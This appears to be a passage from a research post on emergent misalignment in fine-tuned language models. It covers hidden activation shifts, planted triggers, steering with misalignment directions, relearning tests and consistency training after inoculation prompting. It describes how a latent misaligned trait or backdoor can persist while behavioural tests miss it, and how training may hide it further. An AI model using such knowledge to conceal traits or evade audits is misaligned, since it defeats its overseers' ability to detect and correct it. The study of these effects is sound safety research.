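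The similarity score is still useful to developers, who know their training prompts. They could score thousands of candidate system prompts without sampling any answers, then test the closest ones. An outside auditor looking for a planted trigger doesn't have the training examples needed to compute $\mu$, so they would need a method such as the one Haselhorst and colleagues used to find raised mismatches on prompts near a trigger.

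### Adding the shift to a normal model

A shift is more worrying if it can cause a trait than if it only accompanies it. To test this, researchers can take the shift from a fine-tuned model and add it to the original model's activations. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* for models that had learned bad behavior from entirely acceptable data.

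In one training set, the answers recommend preserving data where that is good practice, such as keeping the raw sound recordings from a wildlife survey. Models fine-tuned on these answers also recommended preserving household recordings from smart-home devices, where privacy should have come first. Misaligned answers to privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% across the four original models to 11.9–31.2% after training. In a similar experiment, training on data about choosing farm animals by sex raised misalignment on questions about gender equality from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

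For each layer, the researchers computed $s_\ell$, the mean activation difference at the last token of the training questions. They then gave the original model the test questions, adding $\lambda s_\ell$ at every layer and every token of the question. The original model began to give misaligned answers, clearly more often than when they added a random vector. A shift that training produces in one context can therefore cause misbehavior in another, even in a model whose weights haven't changed.

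This doesn't show that the shift causes misbehavior at the size fine-tuning produced. The researchers tried a range of values for $\lambda$ and used the best one. Adding the shift at every layer also counts it repeatedly, because $s_\ell$ already includes what earlier layers contributed. Suppose the shift grows by 0.1 at each of ten layers and reaches 1. If the residual stream carries every addition forward unchanged, adding $s_\ell$ at each layer produces a total of $0.1 + 0.2 + \dots + 1.0 = 5.5$. Even $\lambda = 1$ would then shift the activations much more than fine-tuning did.

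Bakman and colleagues also reduced the overlap between the training and test questions during fine-tuning by subtracting the test questions' average activation. This substantially reduced misalignment in most settings. The models also learned somewhat less. Their average loss on the training answers fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in normal training. Weaker learning could explain some of the drop in misalignment, but probably not most of it.

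*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) derives a small set of directions for a reckless persona from the original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any fine-tuning. Nadaf had the model read identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and after one that described the speaker as cautious, then computed the directions from the differences in activations. Adding them more strongly to the original model's activations steadily raised misalignment, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero and also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the data.

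Neither study used a cue, but a dose curve like this suggests how a shift too small to change the answers could still matter. The S-shaped curve from the earlier threshold example can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a feature of the prompt pushes two models by 0.3 in the trait direction, and one of them already has a hidden shift of 0.3. The table shows how often each misbehaves.

| Model | Before the push | After the push | Further push needed to reach 10% |
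|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.70 |
| Hidden shift of 0.3 | 1.3% | 6.2% | 0.40 |

The same push raises the rate of misbehavior by about 1 percentage point in the first model and 5 in the second. The shifted model also needs a 43% smaller push to misbehave one time in ten. If the curve is right, a shift that barely changes behavior on ordinary prompts would make the model noticeably easier to mislead.

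The effect could also be zero. Later layers may completely cancel a small shift, or a prompt may push in an unrelated direction. Bakman and colleagues found that the misalignment directions for their three topics were nearly orthogonal. A hidden shift toward ignoring privacy would then add little to the effect of a prompt that encourages physical risks. General tests would also miss the shift, since the fine-tuned models in that study gave misaligned answers to at most 2% of the usual test questions for emergent misalignment.

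The steering comparison with a matched control described earlier would test this prediction directly. To check whether editing a misaligned model's weights had removed its disposition to misbehave, Nadaf used the dose at which misbehavior begins. In one case, misalignment reappeared at the same dose as before the edit. Measuring the probability of a fixed bad answer at low doses would avoid the incoherence that spoiled the attempt in the August experiment, because the model wouldn't have to write anything.

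Activation differences can also help predict changes that ordinary tests detect. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) used 213 publicly available fine-tuned models to train adapters to describe how fine-tuning had changed a model's safety. The adapters worked on models they hadn't been trained on, and generally did better when they could process the fine-tuning difference separately. But the descriptions used as correct answers were based on the models' responses to harmful requests, so the study doesn't test whether activations contain warnings that the responses lack.

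### Faster relearning

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that a person can't recall. Someone who has forgotten a list of words may still learn it faster the second time. Two studies from 2026 find the same effect in language models, though both concern forgetting and neither involves a cue.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, taught a small Qwen model invented facts and then trained it on about 3,000 new ones, which partly displaced the old. A control had seen the same names and possible answers equally often, but never the facts that connected them. Zhou retrained both and measured the gain in the log-odds of the correct answer after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates.

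Averaged over these points, the model that had once known a fact gained 0.177 nats more than the control, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.2. The advantage was similar in all three training runs (0.160, 0.209 and 0.162 nats). Relearning took about 18% fewer updates than learning new facts from nothing. A third version, which had first learned a wrong answer to the same question, did no better than the control, so general practice with the question doesn't explain the advantage.

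The old facts still affected the model's behavior when retraining began. The correct answers had log-odds 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher than in the control, so a sufficiently fine behavioral test would have revealed that the model had once learned the facts. Zhou still found savings after adjusting for this difference.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) connect relearning more closely to a model's internals in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They trained a small transformer on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100 of this fine-tuning, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French stayed largely intact until about step 100 and then deteriorated. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers put it back into the training data before the deterioration, but relearned it much less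 readily if they did so afterwards.

So two models could both write almost no French but differ greatly in how fast they would relearn it, and the difference would be measurable in their representations. This is the clearest case of an internal measurement predicting something that a model's current answers don't. Luo and colleagues found a similar result with English and Turkish and in an artificial grammar, but when they fine-tuned existing code models to change their formatting, they found it only in limited cases.

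The French model lost an ability it had once used everywhere, whereas an inoculated model may never have shown the trait on uncued prompts and may still show it fully when the cue is present. To relearn the trait everywhere, the inoculated model might only need to stop depending on the cue. Relearning could then be fast even if the activations on uncued prompts had never shifted.

There appear to be no published relearning tests on inoculated or backdoored models that would settle this. Gautam and Shah came close in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*. To see how durable inoculation is, they continued training inoculated models on the same harmful data, with a system prompt that named only the subject, such as sports advice. They expected misalignment to rise. Measuring relearning would also require testing the models every few updates and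 comparing them with a matched control that receives the same extra training.

To isolate the effect of an uncued shift, the comparison should include cue-trained models that show the trait equally strongly when cued but differ in how far their uncued activations have moved. If models with larger shifts relearn the trait faster on uncued prompts, the shift predicts relearning speed. If they relearn equally fast, the speed probably comes from the trait they already learned to show when cued.

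### Does closing the behavioral gap remove the shift?

Developers can try to stop a cue from working through consistency training, which trains the model to answer the same way with or without the cue. Gautam and Shah applied one version to inoculated Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They collected about 200 answers that each model gave without its inoculation prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt placed above the questions.

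Before consistency training, models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored. They were not simply obeying the prompt, which had told them to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" outside sports. Consistency training reduced the rate to nearly zero, while training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partially. Consistency training also worked on prompts it hadn't included. The sports models gave misaligned answers at most 3% of the time in response to paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and indirect requests.

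*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with eight questions and five answers to each. With only 40 answers, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The results hold across several models and data sets, so the large reduction isn't in doubt, but the test could easily miss a small remaining rate.

Consistency training may also do more than remove what inoculation left behind. Before any fine-tuning, the three models gave misaligned answers 60.1% of the time on average when told to be "a malicious, evil assistant". After inoculation and consistency training, the rate was roughly 11% to 17%. In a reply to a reader, one of the researchers agreed that the models might now ignore requests for harmful advice. A low rate of misalignment under such a prompt could therefore mean that a model has learned to ignore the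 prompt but still has the old trait.

Gautam and Shah report only behavior, and it is unclear whether anyone has measured an inoculated model's activations after this training. There are two reasons to expect a shift on uncued prompts to remain. First, the training rewards particular answers on cued prompts and does not directly constrain uncued activations. Second, the training is short, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that brief fine-tuning can suppress a behavior long before it erases the representations behind it.

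Consistency training on activations would not remove a trait already present in a cue-trained model's uncued activations. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model to keep its residual stream on a prompt with a misleading addition close to its residual stream on the plain prompt. In a cue-trained model, this would pull the cued activations toward the uncued ones, which serve as the target. If the uncued activations had moved 0.3 of the way toward open misalignment and the cued ones all the way, perfect consistency would leave both at 0.3.

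*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Africa and Mani applied seven forms of consistency training to 108 models with known faults, none of them inoculated. The training usually reduced emergent misalignment, but it increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. They argue that consistency training weakens faults that vary between contexts and can strengthen stable ones. A trait that appears only with a cue varies by definition, so consistency training should weaken it, but a weak trait present on every prompt might persist or grow.

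Consistency training could also make such a trait harder to find. Before consistency training, a tester who knows the cue can add it to a prompt and see what the model has learned. Afterwards, the model answers cued and uncued prompts similarly, and its activations may be similar too. Detecting a remaining shift would require comparing the model's uncued activations before and after consistency training, and comparing them with those of the original model and a matched control that went through the same consistency training. A relearning test on the same models would show whether consistency training had removed the trait or only suppressed it.
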